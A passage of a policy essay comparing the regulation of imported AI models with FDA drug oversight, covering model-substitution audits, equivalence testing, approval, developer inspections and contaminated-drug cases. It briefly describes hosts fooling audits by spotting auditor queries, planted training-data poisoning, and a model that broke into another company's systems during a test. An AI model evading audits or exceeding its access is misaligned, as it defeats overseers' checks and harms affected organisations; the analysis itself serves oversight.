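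Tool calls are only part of what a customer buys. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts of the same named model differ in speed, error handling and the length of text they accept. In late 2025, 24 of the 29 hosts in their sample offered at least one DeepSeek model. A regulator that approved "DeepSeek" by name would have given buyers little information about any of those 24 services.

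### Honest hosts vary, and dishonest ones can hide

A stricter test will wrongly flag honest hosts, because their settings legitimately differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these differences from the use of a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, then adjusts the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Honest differences tend to shift all the replies together, so this adjustment removes most of those differences. If a cheaper model answers only some requests, individual replies still look odd after the adjustment, and the test counts them.

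The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. They also simulated a host that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test detected this substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. An adapted version of Gao's test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected it in the main trials with short replies.

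In one of the remaining combinations, the test missed the substitution most of the time. The substitute, an older Qwen model served from its developer's own platform, answered a quarter of the requests, and the test flagged the host 7% of the time. When a different company served the same older model, the rate was 98%. An auditor who knew only that the host had "passed" could not tell which of these situations applied.

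*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host could also cheat the test by recognising an auditor's questions and sending only those to the real model. Moonshot has published half of its test questions, which helps honest hosts find their mistakes but would also make the test easier for a dishonest host to recognise. Wu and colleagues conclude that a text-based test can reject a host's claim but cannot certify it.

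Certification probably needs the host's cooperation. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the host give cryptographic evidence of the computation it ran for a small random share of requests, and report that this reduces throughput by less than 1%. Another option is hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a record of what it loaded. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that argued for attestation because simple comparisons of output fail when honest systems also vary. Customers cannot impose either method on a host, but a regulator could require either as a condition of sale.

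### Finding no difference does not prove equivalence

A host that has passed an ordinary difference test is in the position of Product B, whose maker could also say that nobody had found a difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the drug regulators' two one-sided tests to quantized models. The number of test questions needed is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

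Here d is the share of questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly, and m is the largest difference in accuracy that the user will accept. The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a version whose accuracy differs by m, and give an 80% chance of certifying one that is equally accurate. On MMLU, a common exam-style test, d is typically 0.14. At that value, showing that two versions are within two percentage points takes 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin takes four times as many.

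Two models can have similar total scores but get different problems right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one Qwen model on 1,000 mathematics problems, using five different samples of the data that guide the compression. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but in 17.66% of comparisons one version was right and the other wrong. At that rate, an equivalence test with a two-point margin would need 2,730 problems.

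Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin declared in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results needed to check it. The claims could still be true, but a drug company that submitted evidence of this kind would not get its generic approved.

A rule for hosts could copy the drug version fairly directly. The regulator would set the margin, and the host would have to prove that its service stayed within it. Choosing what to measure is the hard part. A bank can't tell from a two-point margin in mathematics whether compression has made the model more likely to reveal a customer's data. The FDA already adjusts its criteria for drugs where a small difference in dose can do serious harm, and a model that handles medical records might similarly need a tighter margin than one that drafts advertisements.

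### The case for approval before sale

Proving that a host's model matches the published weights is useful only if those weights were acceptable to begin with. An imported model can't rely on an original's trials, as a generic drug can, so approving one would take the equivalent of a full new-drug application.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined that idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They doubted that a simple version would suit the most advanced models. The regulated product is hard to define because many companies work on a model between its first training and its final use. The harms are too uncertain to assign sensible probabilities, and some could spread well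 beyond the person using the product. They did not rule out approval, and thought that better testing methods and experience with other rules could make it more workable.

Defining the product is harder for open-weight models. Airbnb's customised Qwen differs from the file Alibaba released, and regulators must decide whether it needs its own approval. Requiring approval for every derivative would overwhelm any agency, since users produce thousands of them. Exempting them all would let a company remove a model's safeguards and sell the result under the original approval.

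The argument became much more practical in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model scored near the top of industry tests and cost far less than comparable American models, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed instead that every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, pass tests before entering the American market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could still be taken off the market if later testing found a flaw.

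Requiring approval before sale has a clear advantage over banning Chinese models, since it would also catch a dangerous American one. China could hardly object in principle, because it already makes developers submit their models before offering them to the public. The testing also seems feasible, since NIST (2026) first published its evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. But NIST could publish before the release only because Moonshot had chosen to wait. An approval rule would require the developer to hold back the weights until the tests were finished, and American law has little power over a developer that sells nothing in the United States.

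Just Security also claims that such tests would reduce the risk to "a manageable level", but no one knows whether they would. Drug trials measure effects in patients who resemble those who will take the drug, whereas a test of an AI model samples a tiny fraction of what people may ask it. Regulators also have no long record of comparing AI test results with later harm. A pass would be reasonable evidence that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities, but weaker evidence that it would behave well in someone's product.

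### The voluntary review and its gap

The Trump administration chose a voluntary review of new frontier models and has published little about it. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to release the framework. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover Chinese open models too. If MacCarthy is right, the review omits the models that American businesses import most.

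MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model safer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor. An exemption for open weights would let a developer avoid review of a risky model by publishing its weights.

Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true but not very reassuring, because the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. A better answer would be for testers to remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them.

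The other common objection is that banning a rejected model would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy points out that most users get weights from a few large sites or run them on a few large clouds, and American law can reach both. A ban would not stop a determined attacker with a copy on a disk, but it would keep the model out of most ordinary businesses. Drug approval achieves roughly the same thing, since people who want unapproved pills can still find them online.

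A workable system would probably need two routes, as drug law has. The developer's weights would go through the full tests once. A host would then file something like an abbreviated application, proving that the model it serves matches the tested one within a set margin. A company that had altered the model would need to repeat only the safety tests its changes could plausibly affect. Gao and colleagues found that even light fine-tuning on computer code measurably changed a model's ordinary prose, so a small change may still require many tests.

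### A person in the country who answers for the import

European drug law has a safeguard that the American system lacks. Each company that imports medicines must name a Qualified Person, an expert with specified credentials who personally certifies every batch before release. According to Wosińska's Brookings testimony, the Qualified Person reviews the manufacturing and quality records, may rely on audits, and is legally responsible for the certification. If the drug comes from a country whose inspections the EU does not recognise, a laboratory in the EU must also retest each batch.

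Wosińska wants the United States to copy this. Every importer would designate someone in the country to certify each batch, and American laboratories would test the imports. She argues that most reform proposals only raise the chance of catching a bad factory, whereas this one also creates consequences for a person if a bad batch is released. A manager may gain from releasing a doubtful batch, but someone who could be held liable for it has a strong reason to refuse. Her evidence for this effect is what current and former Qualified Persons told her, which is plausible but weaker than a comparison of defect rates would be. She also wants a gradual start, because importers that can't pass on the cost might stop supplying the drug.

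The EU's AI Act has a milder version for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It applies to the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for free counts if the company does so as part of its business. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years, answers requests from the authorities, and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the rules.

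The representative has a much weaker role than the Qualified Person and does not certify any version of the model or run tests. The role is useful mainly because it gives officials someone to write to, much like the agent whom a foreign drug plant must name to the FDA.

Many imported models don't even need a representative, because the Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its design and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

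The efficient design that makes these models cheap also makes them less likely to need a representative, because it can keep a capable model under the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. A model that uses 16 billion weights at a time, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash does when generating text, would need about 100 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ operations.

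### Whether a host or deployer could sign

A company does not become a model's provider just by hosting or deploying it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original did. Ordinary customisation takes far less. So a European business can run a free Chinese model even if the developer has no representative in the EU and nobody there has vouched for the model itself.

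A host is the obvious candidate to fill this gap. Someone at the host could certify that the model file is the one the developer released, state its precision and settings, and show that the service stays within a declared margin of the reference. This would be less work than a drug importer does, because one laboratory could test the file once on behalf of all hosts, and a host that changed its software would repeat only the equivalence test.

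The host could not certify how the developer made the model. A drug importer can demand batch records because it is paying for the drugs, but a host that downloads free weights is not a paying customer and usually has no contract with the developer. A Qualified Person would refuse to certify drugs without seeing the manufacturing records, and if the law held hosts to that standard, they would have to drop nearly every imported open-weight model. A more realistic certificate would cover what the host controls and state that nobody had verified the training.

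When a company runs downloaded weights on its own machines, there is no host, so only the deployer can sign. One advantage is that the deployer knows what the model is for and what changes it has made. Airbnb, for example, could test its customised Qwen on the support cases it handles, which no outside laboratory could do as well. But the paperwork would be considerable for a company that uses many models, and a small firm probably couldn't manage it.

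The rule would have to cover large deployers as well as hosts. Hosts charge low prices, which leave little to pay for a certifier's time or insurance. If only hosts were liable, some would stop offering imported models, and customers with enough computers could download the same weights and run them without a certificate. The person who signs the certificate should also be liable only for what they could reasonably have checked. Punishing a host's engineer for a fault hidden during training in another country would not lead anyone to find it, and would make the job very hard to fill.

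## Inspecting producers abroad

The FDA sends investigators to check that drug factories still operate as described in their approved applications. Many of these visits are outside the United States.

### How an inspection works

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes three kinds of FDA visit. Before approving a drug, the FDA may visit to check that the data in the application are genuine and that the plant can make the product. Once the drug is on sale, the agency makes routine surveillance visits. It also makes for-cause visits to follow up a specific concern, such as a complaint or an earlier violation.

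The FDA ranks plants for routine visits by risk. Claud (2024), who testified to a House subcommittee, listed the main factors: the type of plant, its record, the date of its last inspection, warning signs such as recalls, and the risk of the products it makes. For a foreign plant, the FDA also considers whether a partner regulator has already inspected it. Inspectors get through as much of the list as staffing allows, so no plant has a fixed date, though an FDA official told an audience that "at some point, we will come," according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

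During a routine visit, investigators examine the systems a plant uses for all its drugs, such as production, laboratory testing and quality control. They might follow one batch from the arrival of its ingredients to the release of the pills, and compare a printed test result with the original computer file. At the end, they give the company a written list of the problems they found.

The FDA then grades the inspection. "No action indicated" means investigators found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means the FDA leaves the company to fix the problems itself. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the FDA to step in, for example with a public warning letter or an import alert, which lets border staff detain the plant's products. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections in fiscal year 2025, of which about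 22% got the best grade, 60% the middle one and 18% the worst.

### What changes when the plant is abroad

The FDA makes surprise visits to American plants, but it has usually told foreign plants the date well ahead. Its current pilot programme defines an announced inspection as one with at least eight weeks' notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) gives the agency's reasons, which include visas, travel, translators, staff safety and the cost of a wasted trip. These difficulties are real, but eight weeks is also long enough to clean a dirty production line or fill in missing records.

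Investigators have also generally relied on the inspected company to provide the interpreter, so a worker who wants to admit that a test failed must do so through someone the employer chose.

Investigators also have a tight schedule. GAO describes a three-week trip covering three plants, with the first report due before the investigator gets home. Most investigators have travelled alone. An investigator who finds suspicious records at the first plant can't easily stay another week, because the second plant is expecting a visit.

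The FDA cannot force its way into a factory in another country, but it can act against a company that delays or refuses an inspection. Most companies that make drugs for Americans want to keep selling them, so they let investigators in.

### About four and a half years between visits

The FDA made 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in the 2023 fiscal year. Dividing the number of plants by the number of inspections gives a rough average interval between visits. These are GAO's counts, with the interval worked out from them:

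| Location | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Plants, January 2024 | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 212 | 592 | 2.8 |
| China | 90 | 487 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 20 | 195 | 9.8 |
| All foreign | 621 | 2,763 | 4.4 |
| United States | 444 | 1,980 | 4.5 |

Intervals vary widely around the average, and a troubled plant may get two visits in a year while a quiet one gets none for a decade. Germany's interval is so long partly because the FDA accepts German inspectors' reports. But the foreign and domestic averages are practically the same, so the common complaint that the FDA visits foreign plants less often was out of date by 2023, at least for foreign plants as a group. How much an investigator can find out on each visit still differs between foreign and domestic plants.

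Both figures were worse than before the pandemic, during which the FDA stopped most inspections. The 2023 total was 36% below that of 2019. The pause left a backlog of plants that the FDA had never inspected or hadn't inspected for five years, and it has to divide its visits between these and the plants that its risk ranking puts first. The Associated Press counted about 2,000 overdue plants in September 2024. The agency has since caught up somewhat. In the 2024 fiscal year it inspected 34% of Indian sites, 28% of Chinese ones and 24% of American ones, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic*. In 2025 it made 546 foreign quality inspections, about the same as the year before. That count leaves out pre-approval visits, so it isn't comparable with the 621.

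The main limit on foreign inspections is the number of investigators. Sweeney counted 210 drug investigators in October 2025, including 20 in a group that specialises in foreign trips. The FDA also has posts in India and China, but in June 2024 four of the seven in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. GAO found that the agency had hired 105 investigators into its general pool since late 2021 and lost the same number. Officials named travel as the biggest cause of these losses. They described one investigator who left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach a Monday inspection in China.

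More money alone won't quickly increase FDA's capacity to inspect foreign plants, because a new investigator typically needs two to three years of experience before inspecting one independently. Experienced colleagues must also provide the training. In March 2025, the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. GAO reported in *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026) that the effect was not yet known.

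### Arriving without warning

The FDA tried unannounced inspections in India in 2014 and 2015, then stopped. Nine years later, a House committee was still asking the agency why it had stopped. Congress ordered another pilot, which began in March 2022 and covers India and China. The FDA plans to make about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections and compare the results. The pilot counts visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced.

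Some of the problems the FDA feared did occur, but they did little damage. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another where staff said they weren't ready, and the FDA sent them to a different plant the next day. Twice they found another country's regulator already there. Inspections in China have been harder because of travel restrictions, visas and new laws on espionage and national security. By May 2024 the FDA had begun 94 unannounced inspections in India but only 16 in China. A related pilot, with interpreters hired by the American government, had not started.

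In May 2025, before the pilot was finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign makers of food, medicines and other medical products. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, report that the share of the FDA India office's inspections that were unannounced rose from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% in the part of fiscal 2026 they cover. The China office's share rose from 19% to 61%. They don't say whether unannounced inspections found more problems, which the pilot was meant to test. In October 2025, Sweeney said the pilot was about 61% complete and its evaluation was still in progress.

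The published grades are weak evidence that advance notice helps plants pass inspections. In fiscal 2025, the worst grade went to 21.6% of inspections in the United States, 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. Chinese plants may have been better, but they were also the most likely to know that the FDA was coming. If China's rate jumps in the 2026 figures, after the rise in surprise visits, advance notice will be the likely reason it was so low in 2025.

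The same grades, from the 2025 drug inspections, don't show the gap the FDA cited in arguing for the expansion. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the agency said inspectors found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even with advance notice. That may be true across food, devices and drugs combined.

### Inspectors who find nothing

How much an inspection finds also depends on the inspector. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) analysed ten years of FDA inspections in India and China, counting only inspectors who had made at least ten in either country. Sixteen of them found problems on every inspection they made in India, more than 325 inspections in all. Two others made 24 inspections there between them and found none. Another found no problems on 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found problems on almost half of their US inspections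 in the same period.

The committee used three inspectors with a reputation for thoroughness as its benchmark. These inspectors reported clean inspections no more than 11.4% of the time in China and 9.5% of the time in India.

Some variation is natural, because the FDA doesn't assign plants at random and an inspector who mostly visits well-run plants will find less. But chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if half of all Indian plants had nothing wrong with them, the chance of 24 clean visits in a row would be about 1 in 17 million. The committee raised the possibility of bribery but offered no evidence of it in these cases. Differences in skill and effort would be enough to produce the pattern. They are a problem even without bribery, because a careless inspector's clean report looks the same on file as a careful inspector's.

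### Ranbaxy's invented test results

A company that forges its records can deceive even a competent inspector. Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug makers, with a big American business. In 2004 a senior manager asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer at the company, to check the data behind its drug applications around the world. Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019) reports that Thakur's team found Ranbaxy had invented results for a great many products. Thakur resigned and in 2005 wrote to the FDA under a false name.

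Investigators knew from the tip where to look, and they inspected the plants again. Federal agents later searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices. But the FDA took until September 2008 to block more than 30 drugs from two Indian factories. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

Part of the case concerned stability tests, in which a company tests samples from a batch every several months to see whether the drug keeps its strength on the shelf. Ranbaxy admitted running some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it had reported to the FDA. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been months apart. The reported results looked like those of an ordinary stability study, so an investigator with three days and a company interpreter would have had little reason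 to doubt them, but Thakur had colleagues who knew how the company had produced them.

### Documents by post and visits by other regulators

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to demand a plant's records without visiting it. It used this power heavily during the pandemic and still finds it useful. Eglovitch reports that records requests led to more than 60% of the quality-related additions to import alerts in fiscal 2024, and to eight of the 13 warning letters sent to Chinese sites. Many of these companies made simple over-the-counter products, and some had plainly failed to do required tests.

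A company can also refuse a records request. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* describes warnings to two Chinese makers of active ingredients that did so. The FDA can treat the refusal itself as a violation, which is why its requests carry any weight in China. But a document review depends on the documents being accurate, and it would probably have passed Ranbaxy's falsified stability studies.

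The other substitute is an inspection by a foreign regulator. Under mutual recognition agreements with the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the FDA can use a partner's report in place of its own visit if it has judged the partner capable of inspecting to American standards. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 392 routine partner inspections that the agency recognised in fiscal 2025. The quality report for the same year counts only 61, perhaps because it covers fewer kinds of product, so the total is uncertain. The regional breakdown of the 392 shows none for India or China.

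The FDA has not made the required finding about India's or China's regulator. To make it, the FDA would have to assess how the regulator trains its inspectors, what rules they enforce and whether they act on what they find. In India, state authorities share the work with the national regulator, so the FDA would have to assess many bodies. The agreements therefore save the most travel to countries where the FDA has the fewest concerns. They also make its investigators' jobs harder, because a larger share of the remaining trips is to India and China.

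European inspectors also visit Indian and Chinese plants, and the FDA can use their reports. It did so about 30 times in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five times in 2023, because the Europeans were travelling less. More sharing would clearly help, but RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes only moderate progress among the regulators that check active ingredients, and a 50% fall in joint inspections.

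### What an AI inspector would look for

Inspectors of an AI developer would also have to concentrate on how the company works, because nobody could read everything that went into the model. If someone had planted 200 harmful documents in a training set of one billion, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing even one. The inspector would learn more by asking where each batch of data came from, who could change it and what checks the developer ran. The inspector could then use the developer's records to trace a few batches back to their sources, much as a drug investigator traces an ingredient. The same records should show whether the developer had trained on another model's outputs.

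Inspectors would next examine the training record, which includes the code, the settings and the copies of the weights that developers save during training. These can be harder to forge than a stability study. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that an inspector start from one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer had lied about the data for that stretch, the two would not match. The inspector would need to rerun only a sample of stretches, but would also need the data and suitable processors, and would have to allow for small numerical differences between machines.

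An inspector would next ask for all of a developer's safety test results, since developers choose which ones to publish. The FDA likewise asks generic makers for their failed bioequivalence studies. A drug plant must also have a quality unit with the authority to reject a batch. To check whether an AI developer's safety staff can stop a release, an inspector could ask when they last delayed a model and what happened afterwards.

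Security matters even for a model that the developer plans to give away, because an intruder or a disloyal employee could alter the weights before publication. An inspector would check who had access to the final file and whether it matches the one the safety team tested.

Inspecting a model developer would be easier than inspecting a drug factory in one respect. A given model is trained only once, so inspectors wouldn't need to repeat a thorough inspection of the same weights every few years. They would have to inspect soon after training, though, before the developer deleted the intermediate copies, and new models come out every few months.

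An importing government can inspect a Chinese AI laboratory only with permission from the company and, in practice, from Beijing. Chinese security laws already worry American drug inspectors, and an AI laboratory's training code is far more sensitive than pill-making equipment. The threat of losing the American market is also weak leverage, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing there, though developers that also sell access abroad have more to lose.

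### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has the strongest legal substitute for inspection. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over the documentation the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

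This resembles the FDA's records requests more than its inspections, since the articles that set out these powers don't mention entering a developer's premises. For an open-weight model, the right to test adds little, because the Commission can already download the weights. The right to ask how the developer made the model is more valuable, but it is weakest for many cheap imports, because providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to keep the technical documentation.

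A Chinese developer might also have a legal reason not to answer. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The Commission could still fine the developer, but would have difficulty collecting the money if the developer had no assets in Europe. Even if the developer answered fully, officials could check its account against the model's behaviour but not against what happened in the laboratory.

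Drug regulators handle that problem by trusting a competent local inspector, but AI regulators can't do this yet. Ten governments and the EU's AI office began forming a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and China was not a founder. An agreement to recognize other countries' inspections would also need a common standard for inspecting developers, which nobody has written.

### Safety reports and outside grades

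Most of what outsiders know about Chinese developers' safety work comes from the developers themselves. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and protect their data. No outside body checks whether the companies keep these commitments.

DeepSeek gave more detail in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated the model as much safer when a separate risk-control system screened conversations. This disclosure was fairly candid, and it matters to importers because the screening system runs on DeepSeek's service. A business that downloads the weights gets the model without that system and has to build its own filter.

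The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) a D, and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI, both American, also got a D, so the low grades were not limited to Chinese companies.

Such grades mainly reward disclosure, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly, and one that publishes an impressive policy may do well even if it ignores the policy. The institute has acknowledged that its criteria favour Western habits of self-regulation and publication, and that Chinese companies face binding rules at home. A low grade is still useful to a buyer because it means there is little public evidence of safety work, and the buyer shouldn't assume that the work happened. It doesn't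 show that a particular model is faulty.

### What China's own regulator checks

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration, which also polices the Chinese internet, runs the system. Its officials sometimes visit companies in person. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that a team had audited one AI company in a conference room at the company's office.

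A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment covers. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. When staff check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

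Some of the standard's requirements would interest a foreign buyer. The company has to sample each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. But a few planted documents would pass easily, because the check is designed to detect forbidden content in bulk. Under the standard, companies should also pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but there is no passing score for any of them.

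The rule also covers only services offered to the public in China, so a developer that just publishes weights for foreigners to download doesn't need to file. If the same model runs in a Chinese service, the filing covers that service with its filters, but the foreign buyer gets the weights without them. A filing number is therefore weak evidence about an imported model, though it may indicate that the model was trained to avoid certain political subjects.

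### Informants inside the laboratory

Whistleblowing exposed Ranbaxy, and in principle it would work against an AI developer too. A regulator could learn more from an engineer who had watched colleagues discard bad test results, or train on data they later denied using, than from any questionnaire. The EU's AI office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025, and European law now protects people in the EU who report breaches of the AI Act to the authorities.

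That protection doesn't extend to employees of Chinese laboratories. Thakur received more than $48 million from the American settlement, but a laboratory employee in China who passed internal records to a foreign government could be prosecuted under the country's state-secrets and espionage laws. Former employees who have moved abroad and staff at foreign cloud providers that rent computers to Chinese developers are more realistic sources. A regulator could offer both groups a reward and a secure way to make contact for much less than an inspectorate would cost.

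## How contaminated drugs passed their tests

Years can pass between FDA inspections of a foreign plant, so patients depend more on laboratory tests of the drugs themselves. Contaminated heparin, valsartan and children's cough syrup still reached patients, and the testing failed for a different reason each time.

### Heparin and the clotting test

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals give it before heart surgery and dialysis. It comes mostly from pig intestines, which thousands of small workshops in Chinese villages process. Dealers called consolidators mix the workshops' output and sell it to companies that refine it into the active ingredient. In 2008, Baxter and APP each supplied about half of the American market. Baxter bought its ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories, which had a plant in Wisconsin and a joint venture in Changzhou, China.

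Neither the FDA nor China's regulators had ever inspected the Changzhou plant, according to BioPharm International's *FDA's Inspection Program Under Scrutiny*. The FDA had confused it with a plant that had a similar name.

Heparin is hard to test because it is a mixture of similar chains of different lengths and varies from animal to animal. Regulators therefore controlled it mainly with a simple test of how well a sample slowed clotting. Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues (2019), in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, point out that this relied on the assumption that any added foreign substance would dilute the heparin, causing the sample to fail for low potency.

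The assumption was wrong for oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), which also slows clotting. Chemists can make OSCS by attaching extra sulfate groups to chondroitin sulfate, an inexpensive natural product that people take for arthritis. A batch containing OSCS could therefore pass. The FDA told reporters in March 2008 that OSCS made up roughly 2% to 50% of the active ingredient in some of the contaminated samples (FDA, 2008).

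Staff at one dialysis centre were the first to notice the problem. Patients became nauseous and short of breath, and their blood pressure fell, often within half an hour of a heparin dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All the centres with reactions used Baxter's heparin, compared with 4.3% of those without, according to *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (2008). Investigators knew the heparin lot for 54 of the reactions, and 52 of those followed a contaminated dose.

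The FDA took longer to identify the contaminant than to identify the brand. It received the first reports on 4 January 2008 and identified OSCS on 17 March. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) says the FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to do this alone, so it turned to outside scientists, two of whom were paid consultants to firms associated with the contaminated heparin. When companies tested samples they had kept, they found OSCS in crude heparin from as early as May 2006, about 20 months before the first reports.

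The death toll is much less certain than people usually suggest. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths, and Devlin and colleagues put it above 100 in North America alone. When the FDA examined 94 reports of deaths, it judged only three to be probably or likely due to heparin, and it didn't know whether those three patients had received contaminated doses. GAO found just 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Many of the patients were already very ill.

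Three is probably too low, since missing paperwork doesn't mean the drug was harmless. The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events in heparin patients for February 2008, compared with 13 for the same month a year earlier. But *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that patients probably received millions of contaminated doses, while doctors reported only hundreds of reactions. Most people who got contaminated heparin seem to have had no reaction that anyone noticed, which helps explain why it stayed on sale for so long.

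Nobody has identified who contaminated the heparin. FDA investigators believed makers of crude heparin had added OSCS to cut costs, and laboratory work in *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* supports deliberate adulteration at that stage. China denied the contamination had happened there and refused the FDA's request to conduct a criminal investigation. Two Chinese consolidators wouldn't give FDA inspectors full access, but the agency still gave both inspections its best grade, "no action indicated".

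Until 2009, the test in the official American standard for heparin measured only the drug's effect on blood. The revised standard requires laboratories to examine the substance itself with nuclear magnetic resonance, which produces a pattern of signals characteristic of heparin's structure, and chromatography, which separates heparin from contaminants with a different electrical charge. Later revisions also limited the length of heparin's chains, partly to stop companies from blending failed lots into good ones.

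### Valsartan and an impurity missing from the list

Valsartan treats high blood pressure and heart failure. In 2012 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient for many pill makers, changed how it made the ingredient. The new process contaminated the drug without anyone adulterating it.

The contamination arose in the step that builds valsartan's tetrazole, a ring of nitrogen and carbon atoms. *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan* describes the likely chemistry. The solvent contained a little dimethylamine, either as an impurity or because some of the solvent had broken down. Sodium nitrite in the mixture turned into nitrous acid under acidic conditions, and the acid reacted with the dimethylamine to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes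 NDMA as a probable human carcinogen, based on tests in animals.

A chemist could have predicted this by considering how the leftover chemicals might react with each other. But routine release tests check for a list of known impurities, and NDMA wasn't on the list. NDMA is also harmful in tiny amounts. Japan's health ministry later set the limit in valsartan at 0.599 parts per million, and a batch could exceed that several times over and still contain the right dose of valsartan.

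*Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* says the impurity was found incidentally during other tests, not in the routine checks on each batch. European regulators heard of it in June 2018, about six years after the process changed. Recalls followed within weeks in Europe, Japan and the United States. They spread to related drugs, and the US recalls eventually covered products from about 16 manufacturers, according to *Analytical Methodologies to Detect N‑Nitrosamine Impurities in Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*.

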